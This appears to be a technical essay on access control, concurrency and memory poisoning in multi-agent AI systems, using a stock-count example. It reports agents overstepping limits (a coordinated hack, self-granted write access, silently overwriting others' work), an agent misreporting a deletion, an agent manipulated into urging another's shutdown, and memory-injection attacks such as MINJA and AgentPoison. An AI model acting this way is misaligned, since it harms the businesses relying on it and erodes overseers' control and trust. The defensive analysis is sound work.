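Many agents can write to an inbox, but only by appending to it, and an agent's grants determine which inboxes it can reach. By default, two agents with the same parent can't write to each other. If the parent allows it, the purchasing agent can send the stock agent a message that the count looks low. This lets the purchasing agent influence the stock agent, but the message identifies the correct sender, and the purchasing agent still can't change the count.

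L3M enforces the grants by creating a capability token for each permission when the agent starts. A token is a value that only one part of the program can create. Every operation on files, Git or the network requires the matching token, and the code that carries out the operation checks the token's limits again. The purchasing agent's Git token could list the stock agent's branch as readable and only the purchasing agent's own branches as writable. The model's request to change the count would then fail regardless of its wording.

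Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They prove, among other things, that an agent's Git token never lets it write another agent's log or grants. The proofs cover individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but haven't proved, that the checks together make the system secure, and they have to trust the operating system and other software L3M runs on. L3M's wild permission lets an agent run commands outside the sandbox. An agent with this permission could rewrite its own grants with one command, and only a review of the command could stop it.

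In Letta, files in an agent's own memory can be marked read-only. According to Agent Skills' *Git-Backed Memory Repos*, a copy of instructions for Letta's agents, only the server or the user can set the mark, and an agent can't remove it or edit a marked file. A check on the agent's side catches forbidden edits early, but the server would reject them anyway.

Shared repositories are more worrying. Tessl's *managing-shared-memory*, which reproduces another of Letta's instruction files, tells agents that they can attach a shared repository to themselves or to another agent with a command that uses the harness's credentials. If the platform also let an agent detach a repository attached to it as read-only and reattach it with the default permission, the agent could give itself write access. A developer who relies on a read-only attachment should test whether the platform allows this.

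Permissions also change over time. In *Collaborative Memory*, a 2025 framework by Rezazadeh and colleagues, the system tracks which users may currently use which agents, and which agents may currently use which resources. It has separate policies for reading and writing, and each entry permanently lists the agents that contributed to it and the resources they used. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a summary of a confidential price list on Monday, and the business withdraws the agent's access to the price list on Tuesday. Because the summary is stored with a list of its sources, the system can apply Tuesday's permissions to it.

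Anthropic's memory stores are less flexible. A developer can attach a store only when a session starts and can't remove it while the session is running. If the purchasing agent has write access by mistake, the developer has to end the session or archive the store. Archiving permanently makes the store read-only for everyone.

### A route without a check

In MemClaw's most instructive failure, the system had correctly identified the caller. Margalit and colleagues set up four groups of six agents in one customer account. One agent in each group wrote two secrets, one for its group and one for itself alone. All 24 agents then tried to get all eight secrets. Of these 192 attempts, 28 were legitimate and 164 should have failed.

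An agent can get an entry from MemClaw by searching for it or by giving its identifier. When the test used identifiers, all 164 improper requests succeeded. Those requests used a tenant key, which gives access to everything in the account, so their success didn't prove that anything was wrong. Margalit and colleagues then tried again with keys for individual agents. MemClaw gives each agent a trust level and requires level 2 to read another group's entries, but an agent at level 1 got one by giving its identifier.

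MemClaw identified the agent making each request, but the code that handled requests by identifier ignored that identity and only checked that the entry belonged to the same customer. The vendor had fixed this by the next day, 31 May 2026, by extending the search filter to these requests. In a new test, all 36 attempts by level 1 agents to read another group's entries failed, while all 36 by level 2 agents succeeded. The service now tells blocked agents that it can't find the entry, so they don't learn that it exists.

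In the original test with the tenant key, 72 of the 164 improper searches (44%) returned a secret, even though each search specified the searcher's own group. In another test with different entries, none of 80 searches from outside the group returned anything, so the filter's success seems to depend on the entries or on how the test works.

Three of the five researchers work for Caura.ai and the other two are at Ben-Gurion University. The group built both MemClaw and the program that tested it. Their account of the gap is believable because they had little reason to invent a flaw in their own product, but it rests on a small test that nobody can repeat now that the service has changed. Their evidence that other routes are safe is weaker because no outsider has checked those routes.

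The gap let an agent read something it shouldn't have, but the same mistake can happen with writes. A memory service might have one route for editing an entry, and others for deleting it, importing a batch of entries, restoring an old version and transferring an entry to a different agent. If $W(a)$ is the set of records that agent $a$ is allowed to write, the rule is

$$a \text{ changes } r \implies r \in W(a)$$

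for every agent $a$ and record $r$. One route without a check is enough to break it. For example, the developer might protect the route for editing and forget the one for deleting. The purchasing agent then can't change the count to 0, but it can delete the count, and a program that treats a missing figure as zero will behave in the same way. A gap in the route for transferring entries would be worse, because the purchasing agent could make itself the owner of the stock record and then edit it with full permission. MemClaw restricts transfers to agents at level 3.

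A gap in the write restrictions also does more damage than one in the read restrictions, because an improper write can mislead every agent that later reads the entry, while an improper read reveals it to one agent.

Putting the check in one place that every request must pass through is safer than repeating it in each piece of code. Anthropic's read-only directory does this for all of the agent's file operations. If a programmer later adds another editing tool to the sandbox, the filesystem will block its writes to that directory too, even if the tool has no check of its own.

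### Records shared between companies

When agents belong to different companies, they may not have an administrator they all trust to manage permissions. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) explore this problem in *From Conversations to Commitments* with Talea, an experimental system in which agents from several organizations negotiate through shared records. In their example, an imaginary airline needs 300 hotel rooms after a flight disruption and has to book them from three competing hotels.

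Talea uses the AT Protocol, a protocol for social networks best known from Bluesky. Each account has its own collection of records and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. A hotel can read an airline's offer and check the signature, but it can't write a new offer in the airline's name without the airline's key. If someone alters a copy of the offer, the signature no longer matches. Each record therefore has a single writer, even though nobody administers the whole network.

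The owner can still change or delete its own records, so a reply includes a fingerprint calculated from the exact content of the record it answers. If the airline accepts 120 rooms at 600 dirhams each and the hotel later raises the price in its offer to 650, the fingerprint in the acceptance still matches the 600-dirham version. Each company has to keep its own copies, because the protocol doesn't guarantee a complete history.

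A signature is reliable evidence of who approved a record only if the system controls who can use the signing key. In Talea's prototype, a program that Eberhardt and Habiba call the bridge holds the accounts' credentials and publishes records on the agents' behalf. When asked to publish under a name, the bridge checks that it is logged in to that account, but this doesn't establish that the caller has the right to use the name. A caller might therefore get the bridge to publish a validly signed acceptance from the airline that no one at the airline had approved. When an agent's credentials are unavailable, the bridge can also publish a reply under the bridge's own account.

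Eberhardt and Habiba propose that each company run a gateway that identifies the caller from its credentials and refuses to sign under any other identity. They haven't built the gateways, and a company that controls its own gateway could still sign a false statement.

In the example with three hotels, each hotel may see its own dealings with the airline but not its competitors' prices, so the shared record gives a hotel no more than an ordinary log of a two-way conversation would. Only the airline can see all three deals and the private record that links them. Nothing in the deals points back to that record. Eberhardt and Habiba think the system might help people inside the airline, such as an auditor who joins later and wants to know why one hotel got 120 rooms. They haven't tested this, and they say separate logs could offer the same evidence if the airline also recorded the links between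 them.

Read access must be protected separately here. The AT Protocol distributes records through relays, and anyone who can reach a relay can read everything it carries. The hotels would therefore need a restricted channel, which the protocol doesn't provide.

### Ways around a correct permission

An agent with read-only permission may still be able to change a record by bypassing the official tools that enforce that permission. Suppose the stock record is a file on the business's server, and the purchasing agent's memory tool blocks edits to it. If the agent also has a shell that runs under the account that owns the file, it can overwrite the count with one command. The operating system allows this because it checks which account made the request, not which agent is using that account. The business can prevent this by running each agent under its own account, or by confining the purchasing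 agent to a sandbox where the file is read-only.

Even when an agent's directory is read-only, developers can edit the contents of one of Anthropic's memory stores through the API, for instance to correct a bad entry. They need to keep the API key where the purchasing agent can't find it, or the agent could use it to change the count.

The same problem can arise with any credential. If the purchasing agent is allowed to read a configuration file that contains the stock agent's key, it can use the key to write to the stock record, and the log will attribute those writes to the stock agent. If both agents use one database password, the database can't make the stock record read-only for one and writable for the other.

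Read-only access is harder to reason about when agents use local copies. When a company runs Anthropic's agents on its own machines, the memory directory is a copy of the store. A program downloads the copy before the agent's tools run and keeps it synchronized with the original. If the purchasing agent managed to change the count in its copy from 40 to 0, the program might upload the change, discard it, or leave it in the copy. If the program uploaded the change, the permission would have failed. If it left the change in the copy, the original count would still be 40, but the purchasing agent would read 0 and buy parts that the business doesn't need.

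Letta's agents have local copies too. According to the instructions on Tessl, the harness automatically pushes an agent's commits only from repositories the agent has permission to write to. But the agent also has Git and working credentials for the repository, so it can try to push the commits itself. A read-only attachment is therefore secure only if the server refuses the push. Letta blocks agents from opening each other's local copies, so the purchasing agent can't tamper with the stock agent's copy directly.

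Finally, both agents may be able to write to some other shared place. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used a shared, unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported for the evaluation group METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Almost anything can serve as such a place, including a temporary folder, a shared calendar or the comments on a support ticket. If the purchasing agent leaves a file named "corrected stock count" in a folder that the stock agent checks, the stock agent may copy the figure into the stock record, even though every permission is working as intended.

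## Overwriting, tampering and stale reads

If the stock agent is the only writer of the stock record, no other agent can overwrite the count, delete it or change its format, provided the permissions work and nobody bypasses them. But the purchasing agent can still act on a count that was right when it read it and has changed since.

### Lost updates

Suppose the business lets both agents write to the stock record, which says 40. The purchasing agent sends 15 faulty parts back to the supplier just as a delivery of 20 arrives, so the count should end up at 40 − 15 + 20 = 45. Instead, this happens:

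1. The purchasing agent reads 40.
2. The stock agent reads 40.
3. The purchasing agent subtracts 15 and writes 25.
4. The stock agent adds 20 to the 40 it read earlier and writes 60.

The record now shows 60, as if nobody had returned any parts. If the purchasing agent writes last, the record shows 25 and the delivery is missing. Programmers call it a lost update when an agent working from an older version of the record overwrites another agent's change. Both agents calculated correctly, and neither got an error message.

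Databases have the same problem, but language-model agents make it worse because they are slow. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that a database transaction takes milliseconds, while an agent's work takes seconds to minutes, most of it inference. During that time, other agents can change a value that the agent has already read.

A single writer prevents lost updates as long as it handles one event at a time. The purchasing agent has to report the return to the stock agent, which changes the count from 40 to 25 and then to 45. If the business runs two sessions of the stock agent at once and both can write to the record, they can still overwrite each other's updates.

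Alternatively, the agents can send the database changes instead of totals. "Subtract 15" and "add 20" give 45 in either order. Lyu and colleagues distinguish writes like these, which build on the existing value, from blind writes, which replace it regardless of what it was. Blind writes are safer to repeat. If an agent isn't sure its request got through, it may send it again. Setting the count to 25 twice does no harm, but subtracting 15 twice makes the count too low. The agent's harness can prevent this by giving each change an identifier, so the database can ignore repeats.

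When several agents start from the same version of a record and the last write wins, only one of their changes survives. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), a single-author preprint about a server that manages shared text for agents, reports tests in which four agents each tried to make ten changes to one record. In each of 480 runs, 10 of the 40 changes survived. In another 479 runs, the server refused any write that started from an old version, and the agent reread the record and retried. All 40 changes survived, but the median run took 131 seconds instead of 38.

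Khan acknowledges that both results follow from the rules of the two systems, so they confirm that the software works as designed but don't measure how often agents overwrite each other in practice. Khan also mentions a test in which four agents wrote to one key and silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials, but the section the paper cites for this test describes a different experiment.

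### Deletion, format changes and tampering

With two writers, the purchasing agent could also delete the count while clearing out files that looked old, or change its format. If it buys parts in boxes of ten, it might replace "40" with "4 boxes", and a program that expects a number would then fail or read 4. A single writer can keep to one format, although it can still confuse every reader by changing it.

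People can also tamper with a record. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tried for two weeks to break a group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and had email accounts, files, a command line and access to the chat service Discord. One researcher, who had no authority over an agent called Ash, persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. The text was on a web page that the researcher could edit, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file.

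The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules to the constitution. One of them, Agents' Security Test Day, called for agents to try to shut down other agents. When someone told Ash to check what day it was, Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to make it shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed them from the server when asked to enforce the list. Ash also gave other agents the link to the constitution and explained what it was for.

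The researcher did all this without writing to Ash's memory file. Making that file read-only for outsiders would have changed nothing, because it contained only a link to text the researcher controlled. If Ash had saved a copy of the text, later edits would not have reached it automatically, though the researcher might have talked Ash into accepting them. The stock record would have the same weakness if it linked to the supplier's website for the number of parts in a box.

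This single case shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. In another case, a researcher told an agent called Jarvis that a bank account number in a stored email was wrong, and asked it to correct the email on disk. Jarvis shared storage with the email server, so it probably could have made the change, but it refused despite several attempts to persuade it.

Refusals like this are weak protection. Shapira and colleagues warn that a failed attack may succeed on another try, and report that several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's human owner before one succeeded. That researcher opened a new private channel under the owner's name and told the agent, Ash, to delete its memory and configuration files, which it did. Write restrictions on other agents can't prevent this, because the attacker used an agent that was allowed to change the files.

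### An owner that rewrites its own history

The owner of a single-writer record can also cover up its own mistakes, even without meaning to. Suppose the stock agent enters 140 on Monday, and the purchasing agent reads it and decides not to buy anything. On Tuesday, the stock agent corrects the count to 40. On Wednesday, the record shows only 40, so it looks as if the purchasing agent ignored a low count.

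An append-only record would show both figures, but something other than the owner has to enforce the append-only rule. Shapira and colleagues describe the daily logs in OpenClaw's memory system as append-only, yet they also say that an agent could modify all of its memory files, so the rule was only a convention. A business also cannot rely on an agent's own account of what it did. Ash once reported that it had deleted a secret when the data was still there and easy to recover. A log that only the harness can write, like the one in L3M, avoids both problems.

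### Stale reads

Suppose the purchasing agent reads 40 at 9:00 and spends two minutes comparing suppliers. At 9:01 a delivery arrives, and the stock agent raises the count to 100. At 9:02 the purchasing agent orders 60 more parts, which the business doesn't need. This is a stale read, a decision based on a value that has changed since the agent read it. It happened even though nobody overwrote anything and the purchasing agent had no permission to write to the count.

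Lyu and colleagues explain that a value stays unchanged in an agent's context after the agent reads it. If the record later changes, the agent keeps treating the old value as true until it rereads the record or receives notice of the change.

Khan gives an example in which four agents fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Each agent owns one record, and all four consult a fifth, which describes the database. Two agents read version 3 of this record, which specifies the database system PostgreSQL. Another agent then creates version 4 by changing the description to a different system, SQLite, for testing. The first two agents then write a migration script and a set of tests for PostgreSQL. Both are internally consistent but written for the wrong database, and no error message appears.

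Khan calls the database description a read-only record, but it is read-only for just three of the four agents, and the fourth changes it. If it were read-only for everyone, it could not become stale.

Lyu and colleagues recorded a real example on a cluster of servers. One agent had to find and repair every service that was running a faulty version of some software. Another had to set up a trial copy of one of these services, which would later take a small share of live traffic. The first agent listed the faulty services before the trial copy existed. The second agent then looked up the service's current version and created a copy running the same version. About two seconds later, the first agent repaired the services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was still running the faulty software.

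If either agent had finished before the other started, the trial copy would have ended up with the right software. The two agents never wrote to the same object, so giving each object a single writer would not have helped. Lyu and colleagues attribute the bug to reads, which dividing up write access does not constrain.

### Checking before a write

The usual remedy is to check, at the moment an agent writes, that everything it read is still current. If $R$ is the set of records the agent has read, $v_{\text{read}}(r)$ is the version of record $r$ that it saw, and $v_{\text{now}}(r)$ is the present version, the system accepts the write only if

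$$v_{\text{now}}(r) = v_{\text{read}}(r) \quad \text{for every } r \in R$$

This method is called optimistic concurrency control, because agents work as if there will be no conflict, and the system checks for one at the end. In S-Bus, the server logs which version of which record it sends to each agent, so the agents don't have to keep track. When an agent submits a write, the server briefly blocks all other writes, checks whether the versions the agent read are still current, and makes or rejects the change. In the Django example, it would reject the migration script, and the agent would read version 4 and write a new script for SQLite.

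The check has to cover every record the agent read. Web servers have been able to check the version of a single page since 1999, but Khan points out that this protects only the page someone is changing. If the purchasing agent writes to the order record, checking only that record would not reveal a change in the stock count.

Some systems compare a hash (a fingerprint of the content) instead of a version number. If the count goes from 40 to 100 and back to 40, the hash is unchanged and the system accepts the write, whereas a version number would have gone up by two and caused a rejection. The hash is good enough for an agent that only needs the present count, but an agent investigating missing parts needs to know that the count changed.

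Khan tested the check on four agents designing a data pipeline. Each agent wrote only its own part of the design but read all four parts. With the check off, 590 of 639 writes (92%) came from an agent that had read an outdated version of another part. With the check on, none of the 638 writes the server accepted did. The server rejected 14 to 16 writes in an average run, about as many as it accepted, so the agents had to redo much of their work.

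Every record in this experiment had a single writer, so the rate of stale reads can reach 92% even when no agent can overwrite another's records. However, the rate depends heavily on the set-up, in which all four agents read everything and wrote at the same time. Khan ran the experiment on eight kinds of business, from healthcare to gaming, and attributes the similar rates, all between 90% and 94%, to the structure of the test.

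It's also unclear how much harm the stale reads did, because Khan didn't compare the quality of the designs. In a separate experiment with 600 runs, in which each agent again had its own record, a language model rated every final result coherent, both with and without the check. Khan hasn't compared the model's ratings with people's, and a perfect score in both conditions might mean that the model missed real problems. S-Bus reliably detects that a record has changed, but there is no evidence yet that this improves the work when every record has a single writer.

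The check also depends on the server knowing what the agent read. An agent often relies on something it fetched many steps earlier. In one of Khan's experiments, when agents referred to a record, they had fetched it in that same step only 26% of the time. S-Bus can cover many of the other cases because it keeps its log for the whole session. But if the purchasing agent learned the stock count from a message, the log has no entry for it. Khan also assumes that agents are honest about which versions they used, so S-Bus would not stop a hijacked agent that lied about them.

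The sequence of steps also matters when a write is tied to an action outside the system. If the purchasing agent emails the supplier before updating the order record, rejecting the update comes too late to stop the order. The business would have to check the count, record the order and only then send it. Even then, a delivery could arrive a second later and make the order unnecessary.

### Several agents writing one text

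Version checks preserve every agent's changes, which is useful only if the changes are compatible. Khan had four agents work on a single shared text in 180 runs, on tasks such as rebalancing an investment portfolio or updating a patient's record. A judge found contradictions in all 90 final texts when the check was on and in 77 of 90 (85.6%) when it was off.

According to Khan, most contributions disappeared without the check. With it, each agent retried until more of its changes got in, so the text might set the share of equities at 65% and later at 60%. The same unvalidated judge assessed the results, which were terrible under both arrangements. Khan recommends that agents take turns when they work on one text.

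Up-to-date information didn't help there either. In another experiment, Khan gave one agent an old copy of a shared text and accepted its writes. The judge found problems in 29% of these runs, compared with 41% of runs in which every agent had the latest text. Khan suggests that the agents with the latest text all proposed similar fixes to the same problem, while the one with the old copy worked on something else.

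*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles contradictions differently. Its shared memory stores each claim separately, with its evidence and a status: proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. In the version for tracking software projects, a new claim replaces the current one if its evidence is stronger. For example, code changes count for more than people's notes. If the evidence is equally strong, the newer claim wins, and a language model decides any remaining cases. The memory keeps the losing claim and marks it as contested or superseded.

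If the stock agent reported 40 from a delivery note and the purchasing agent guessed 25, this memory could show 40 as the current count and 25 as a contested claim. In Khan's shared text, both figures could appear with nothing to show which one to use.

Zhou and colleagues tested LatticeMind on 75 questions from ConflictBank, a benchmark in which sources disagree. LatticeMind answered 97% correctly, compared with 63% for a single agent that read all the sources and 61% for the best of several methods for combining agents' answers, including voting and debate. Results on four planning benchmarks were mixed, and LatticeMind didn't replace methods that let agents deliberate repeatedly.

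In LatticeMind, any agent can replace the stock agent's figure by submitting a claim with stronger evidence. This helps when the stock agent is wrong, but it also gives an attacker a reason to fake evidence. A single-writer record gives the business a simpler guarantee, because only the stock agent can write the count. Other agents can't replace its figure, even when they are right.

### Locks and selective repairs

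Locking a record while an agent is using it also prevents conflicts. Lyu and colleagues describe the standard method, two-phase locking. An agent takes a shared lock before it reads a record and an exclusive lock before it writes one, and keeps its locks until it has finished. Several agents can hold a shared lock on the same record, but no agent can write to it until they release their locks.

Holding a shared lock on a record while using it prevents stale reads, but it works badly for agents that think for minutes at a time. It also weakens one-way flow, because an agent with read-only access can delay the record's owner. If the purchasing agent holds a shared lock on the stock count while it compares suppliers, the stock agent can't record a delivery. Under optimistic concurrency control, the reader has to start again instead if the count has changed.

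An agent that starts again, though, may have to throw away minutes of language-model inference because of one change. Agents also tend to read far more than they need, such as a whole folder of code to find one function, so many of the changes that trigger a restart don't matter to the task.

Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent to avoid these restarts. It sets an order for the agents at the start and lets them all work at once, aiming for the same result as if they had worked one at a time in that order. When one agent changes something that another has read, CoAgent notifies the second agent if the change could affect its work. The second agent then uses its model to judge whether the change matters, and redoes only the actions that depended on the old value. If a write happens out of order, CoAgent undoes and reapplies it, using an undo operation that each tool must supply in advance.

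In the trial copy example, suppose the repairing agent comes first in the order. When it fixes the service, CoAgent notifies the other agent that the software version has changed. That agent can then update the trial copy without repeating the rest of its work. The notice goes from the agent that made the change to the agent that read the old value, which is the direction one-way flow allows.

On ten sets of tasks that Lyu and colleagues chose because the agents would conflict, uncoordinated agents succeeded in only 13% of trials. Two-phase locking was 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and agents deadlocked, each waiting for another's lock, an average of 0.81 times per trial. Optimistic concurrency control was slower than running the agents one after another and used 1.83 times as many tokens. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running them one after another, used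 1.15 times as many tokens, and came within 5% of the same success rate.

The 13% is the clearest evidence that these conflicts can ruin the result, at least on tasks that cause them. CoAgent relies on a language model to recognize which changes matter. With a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the notified agent got this wrong in 5% of trials. If the purchasing agent wrongly dismissed a notice that the count had gone up to 100, it would still order the 60 unnecessary parts, whereas a version check would reject the order.

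### Coding agents and shared files

Many systems of coding agents use a method borrowed from programming teams, in which each agent works on its own copy of the code and the system merges the copies afterwards. This prevents overwriting while the agents work, but it can hide other conflicts until the merge. If one agent renames a function and another writes new code that uses the old name, each copy works on its own but the merged program fails.

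In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe STORM, a system that lets several agents work in one shared folder. A manager agent assigns each of the others its own set of files. The agents may still edit files outside their set, so this is looser than a single-writer rule. Each time an agent tries to edit a file, STORM checks every file that agent has read and rejects the edit if any has changed since. It sends back the current text and a list of what changed, so the agent can try again. It also briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work.

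Liu and colleagues tested STORM with four agents on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark of 16 software projects with automatic tests. The first figure in the table is the average percentage of tests passed per project. The second is the percentage of tests passed across all projects combined, which gives more weight to large projects.

| Model | One agent | Separate copies | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 / 20.7 | 63.8 / 24.6 | 82.5 / 46.2 |
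| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 / 34.0 | 57.4 / 16.7 | 70.5 / 61.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 / 26.8 | 44.0 / 18.5 | 63.2 / 32.3 |

STORM beat separate copies with every model. It also did better than a single agent on large projects, but the single agent had a higher average per project with Qwen and DeepSeek. The single agent also cost less for each percentage point it achieved. The checks may not account for all of STORM's advantage, because its agents can also see each other's changes immediately and leave code comments explaining their work.

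Liu and colleagues also tried telling Sonnet agents in a prompt to stay out of each other's way. This gave 65.4% per project, close to the result for separate copies. Liu and colleagues say the agents often broke these instructions and silently overwrote each other's work.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had similar trouble with voluntary rules. Its agents coordinated through a shared file, which they were meant to lock before changing. Some agents failed while holding the lock, and others updated the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. In a later account, Cursor adds that agents didn't seem to understand why holding a lock mattered, and that more prompting didn't help.

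Cursor then switched to optimistic concurrency control, which was simpler and more robust. But with no hierarchy, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem from start to finish. Cursor eventually divided the agents into planners and workers.

These are a company's accounts of its own experiments, without controlled comparisons. They suggest that besides protecting files from conflicting writes, someone has to be responsible for each piece of work. Single-writer records make this easier by giving each record an obvious owner. For example, the stock agent is responsible for fixing a wrong stock count.

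### Append-only records and the CALM theorem

Locks, version checks and notices are all forms of coordination, and they cost time. The CALM theorem describes which programs can do without it. CALM stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". A program is monotonic if new information can add to its conclusions but never forces it to withdraw one. If $Q(A)$ is the set of conclusions that the program draws from a set of facts $A$, this means

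$$A \subseteq B \implies Q(A) \subseteq Q(B)$$

The computer scientist Joe Hellerstein proposed the idea as a conjecture in 2010, and *Relational transducers for declarative networking* (2010) proved a version of it for database queries. *Keeping CALM* (2019) explains that a program can guarantee consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) gives a more general proof that doesn't depend on databases.

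Suppose the stock record is an append-only list of deliveries and corrections, and the business has an accounts agent that pays an invoice once it finds the matching delivery. This check is monotonic because no later line will remove a delivery from the list. The accounts agent can therefore safely work from an hour-old copy, and at worst it will pay an hour late.

The stock count isn't monotonic, because a new line can lower the total. When someone adds a line for the 15 returned parts, anyone who relied on the old total has to withdraw their conclusion. All readers will reach the same total once they have every line, because the order of addition doesn't matter. But the purchasing agent has to decide at some point whether to buy, and may not know that a line is missing.

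An append-only record therefore prevents lost updates, but whether it prevents stale reads depends on what the reader does with it. Even the accounts agent's task stops being monotonic if a later line can cancel a delivery, because the agent must then make sure there is no cancellation before it pays.

Giving the record a single owner helps here. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) shows that some tasks that seem to need coordination can be done without it if the computers can conclude that a fact doesn't exist. The stock agent can do this with its own record. Nobody else can add a line, so if the list has no cancellation, nobody has recorded one. The accounts agent can't be sure, because its copy is an hour old. But if the stock agent numbers its lines and ends each day with a line that closes that day's deliveries to further changes, the accounts agent can check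 that it has every line and then safely pay for those deliveries.

Deleting old lines is harder because the stock agent has to find out whether any reader still needs last year's deliveries before it deletes them, so the readers must be able to reply to it. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* gives a similar task, finding and deleting data that no computer in a network still uses, as an example of one that always needs coordination.

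## False and hostile entries that readers take in

A purchasing agent can read the latest version of a record that nobody has tampered with and still buy the wrong thing, because the record itself may be false. Suppose the stock record correctly shows 40 units, and a supplier that wants to sell more parts sends the business an email:

1. The supplier writes that 30 of the 40 units come from a dangerous batch and that the business must write them off. This is a lie.
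2. The stock agent believes the email and lowers the count to 10. It owns the record, so the system accepts the write.
3. The purchasing agent reads 10. It has permission to read the record and has the latest version, so a version check finds nothing wrong.
4. The purchasing agent orders 30 units from the same supplier, which is within its budget.

Both agents stayed within their permissions, and the log correctly shows who did what. The purchasing agent never saw the email. Biba's rule against reading less trusted data would have prevented the purchase, but only by stopping that agent from reading the stock record at all.

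A simple program that reorders parts whenever the count drops below 20 would have made the same mistake. But a language model is also open to prompt injection, so an entry can change how it does its job. If the supplier's email also told automated buyers to stop comparing prices, and the stock agent copied that line into the notes beside the count, the purchasing agent might obey it on every later order. Zha and Wang (2026) argue in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that, for agents, reading can therefore be more dangerous than writing.

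The business can reduce this risk by limiting the stock record to part numbers and quantities, which leaves no room for instructions. This limit would not keep out a wrong quantity, such as the false 10.

### An agent that reads its own mistakes

A record can also go wrong when nobody is lying. Many agents read their own earlier entries before they write new ones, so one mistake can lead to another. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving an agent an append-only store of ten records, all about one figure for an invented company. Some of the records had one digit wrong. At each step, the agent received eight random records, answered a plain question about the figure, and added its answer to the store. After 150 steps, the store held 160 records.

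In the main test, nine of the first ten records were false. Chen and colleagues ran it 220 times with five small open models. In 173 runs, more than half of the store's records were false at the end. In 39, the agent brought the false share below a third, and the other eight ended in between. The more false records the agent received, the more likely it was to repeat the falsehood, so the stores tended towards one extreme or the other.

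In the worst runs, the false share reached 0.994. It couldn't go any higher, because nothing ever leaves an append-only store and one of the original ten records was true:

$$\frac{160 - 1}{160} \approx 0.994$$

The append-only rule protected the true record perfectly, but by the end it was one line among 160.

No attacker took part in the experiment. Chen and colleagues planted the first nine false records, and the agent wrote the rest. The result shows that a store with many errors can stay that way through the agent's own writing, but not that a clean store will drift to 99% false by itself. Stores that started half false ended up mostly false more often than those that started 90% false.

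The figures also depend on how the agent searches its store. When Chen and colleagues replaced the random selection with a ranking by similarity of meaning, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell by 50 percentage points for stores that began with one false record in ten, but rose by about 7 points for stores that began with nine in ten.

A larger model didn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues had predicted that fewer than half of the stores would end up mostly false with frontier models, but all 20 ended up mostly false with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prior knowledge helped somewhat. In a test on 36 real facts, when every record the agent received was false, it repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts that models knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Agents are even more vulnerable to a false stock count, because no model can learn from its training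 how many parts are on a shelf.

In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) measured how false entries affect an agent's answers. They used the model Qwen2.5-32B to generate 200 short documents and, for each, five correct facts and five altered ones. They had an agent answer questions from its memory and scored the answers from 0 to 1 with F1, which measures how closely an answer matches the correct one. The agent scored 0.474 when its memory admitted every fact and 0.840 when a filter removed nearly all the false ones. Discarding 40% of the facts at random gave 0.443, so the improvement didn't come from having a smaller memory.

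Zhang and Li deliberately made half of the facts false, so their experiment shows how much damage that many errors can do, but not how many errors an agent would make on its own.

### Outside text stored as memory

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, sort attacks that plant false entries according to the access they need. AgentPoison requires the attacker to add entries directly to the agent's document collection. It succeeded more than 80% of the time when planted entries made up less than 0.1% of the collection. Refusing write permission to outsiders would stop it, but an attacker without that permission can try to get an agent to write the false entry instead.

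But it would not stop MINJA, which Dong and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The attacker only asks the agent questions, as any user might, but words them so that the agent itself writes a misleading record. The agent may retrieve that record later, when someone else asks about a related subject. In another attack, eTAMP, the attacker only changes a web page that the agent visits during its normal work. The supplier in the running example could do something similar, because the stock agent reads whatever arrives in its inbox.

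The success rates of these attacks are easy to misread. An agent has to store the false entry, retrieve it later and then act on it, so the chance of harm is

$$P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

An attack that usually works once the agent retrieves the planted entry can still fail in most cases overall. InjecMEM, an attack that takes a single interaction, succeeded in 76.6% of the cases in which the agent retrieved the entry but in only 35.6% of all cases, which implies that the agent retrieved it a little under half the time. Lin and colleagues warn that rates from different attacks aren't comparable, because each group of researchers tested under its own conditions.

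An agent that searches a large memory may never come across the planted entry, especially if there are many genuine entries on the same subject. But the purchasing agent reads the stock count before every order, so any false count is sure to reach it, and the middle term is 1.

The delay between the steps makes these attacks hard to detect. An email can arrive on Monday and cause a bad purchase three weeks later, in a different session. Lin and colleagues point out that a monitor examining one exchange at a time can't observe both events.

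### Summaries that lose the warning signs

Agents often store a summary instead of the original text, and the summary may leave out details that would have made a reader suspicious. Suppose the supplier writes, "We haven't tested them yet, but some of your units might be faulty." The stock agent condenses this to "30 units faulty", and the purchasing agent can't tell that the supplier was unsure. Lin and colleagues describe a test called PASB in which agents' notes sometimes stated a claim with more confidence than the user had. When the testers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

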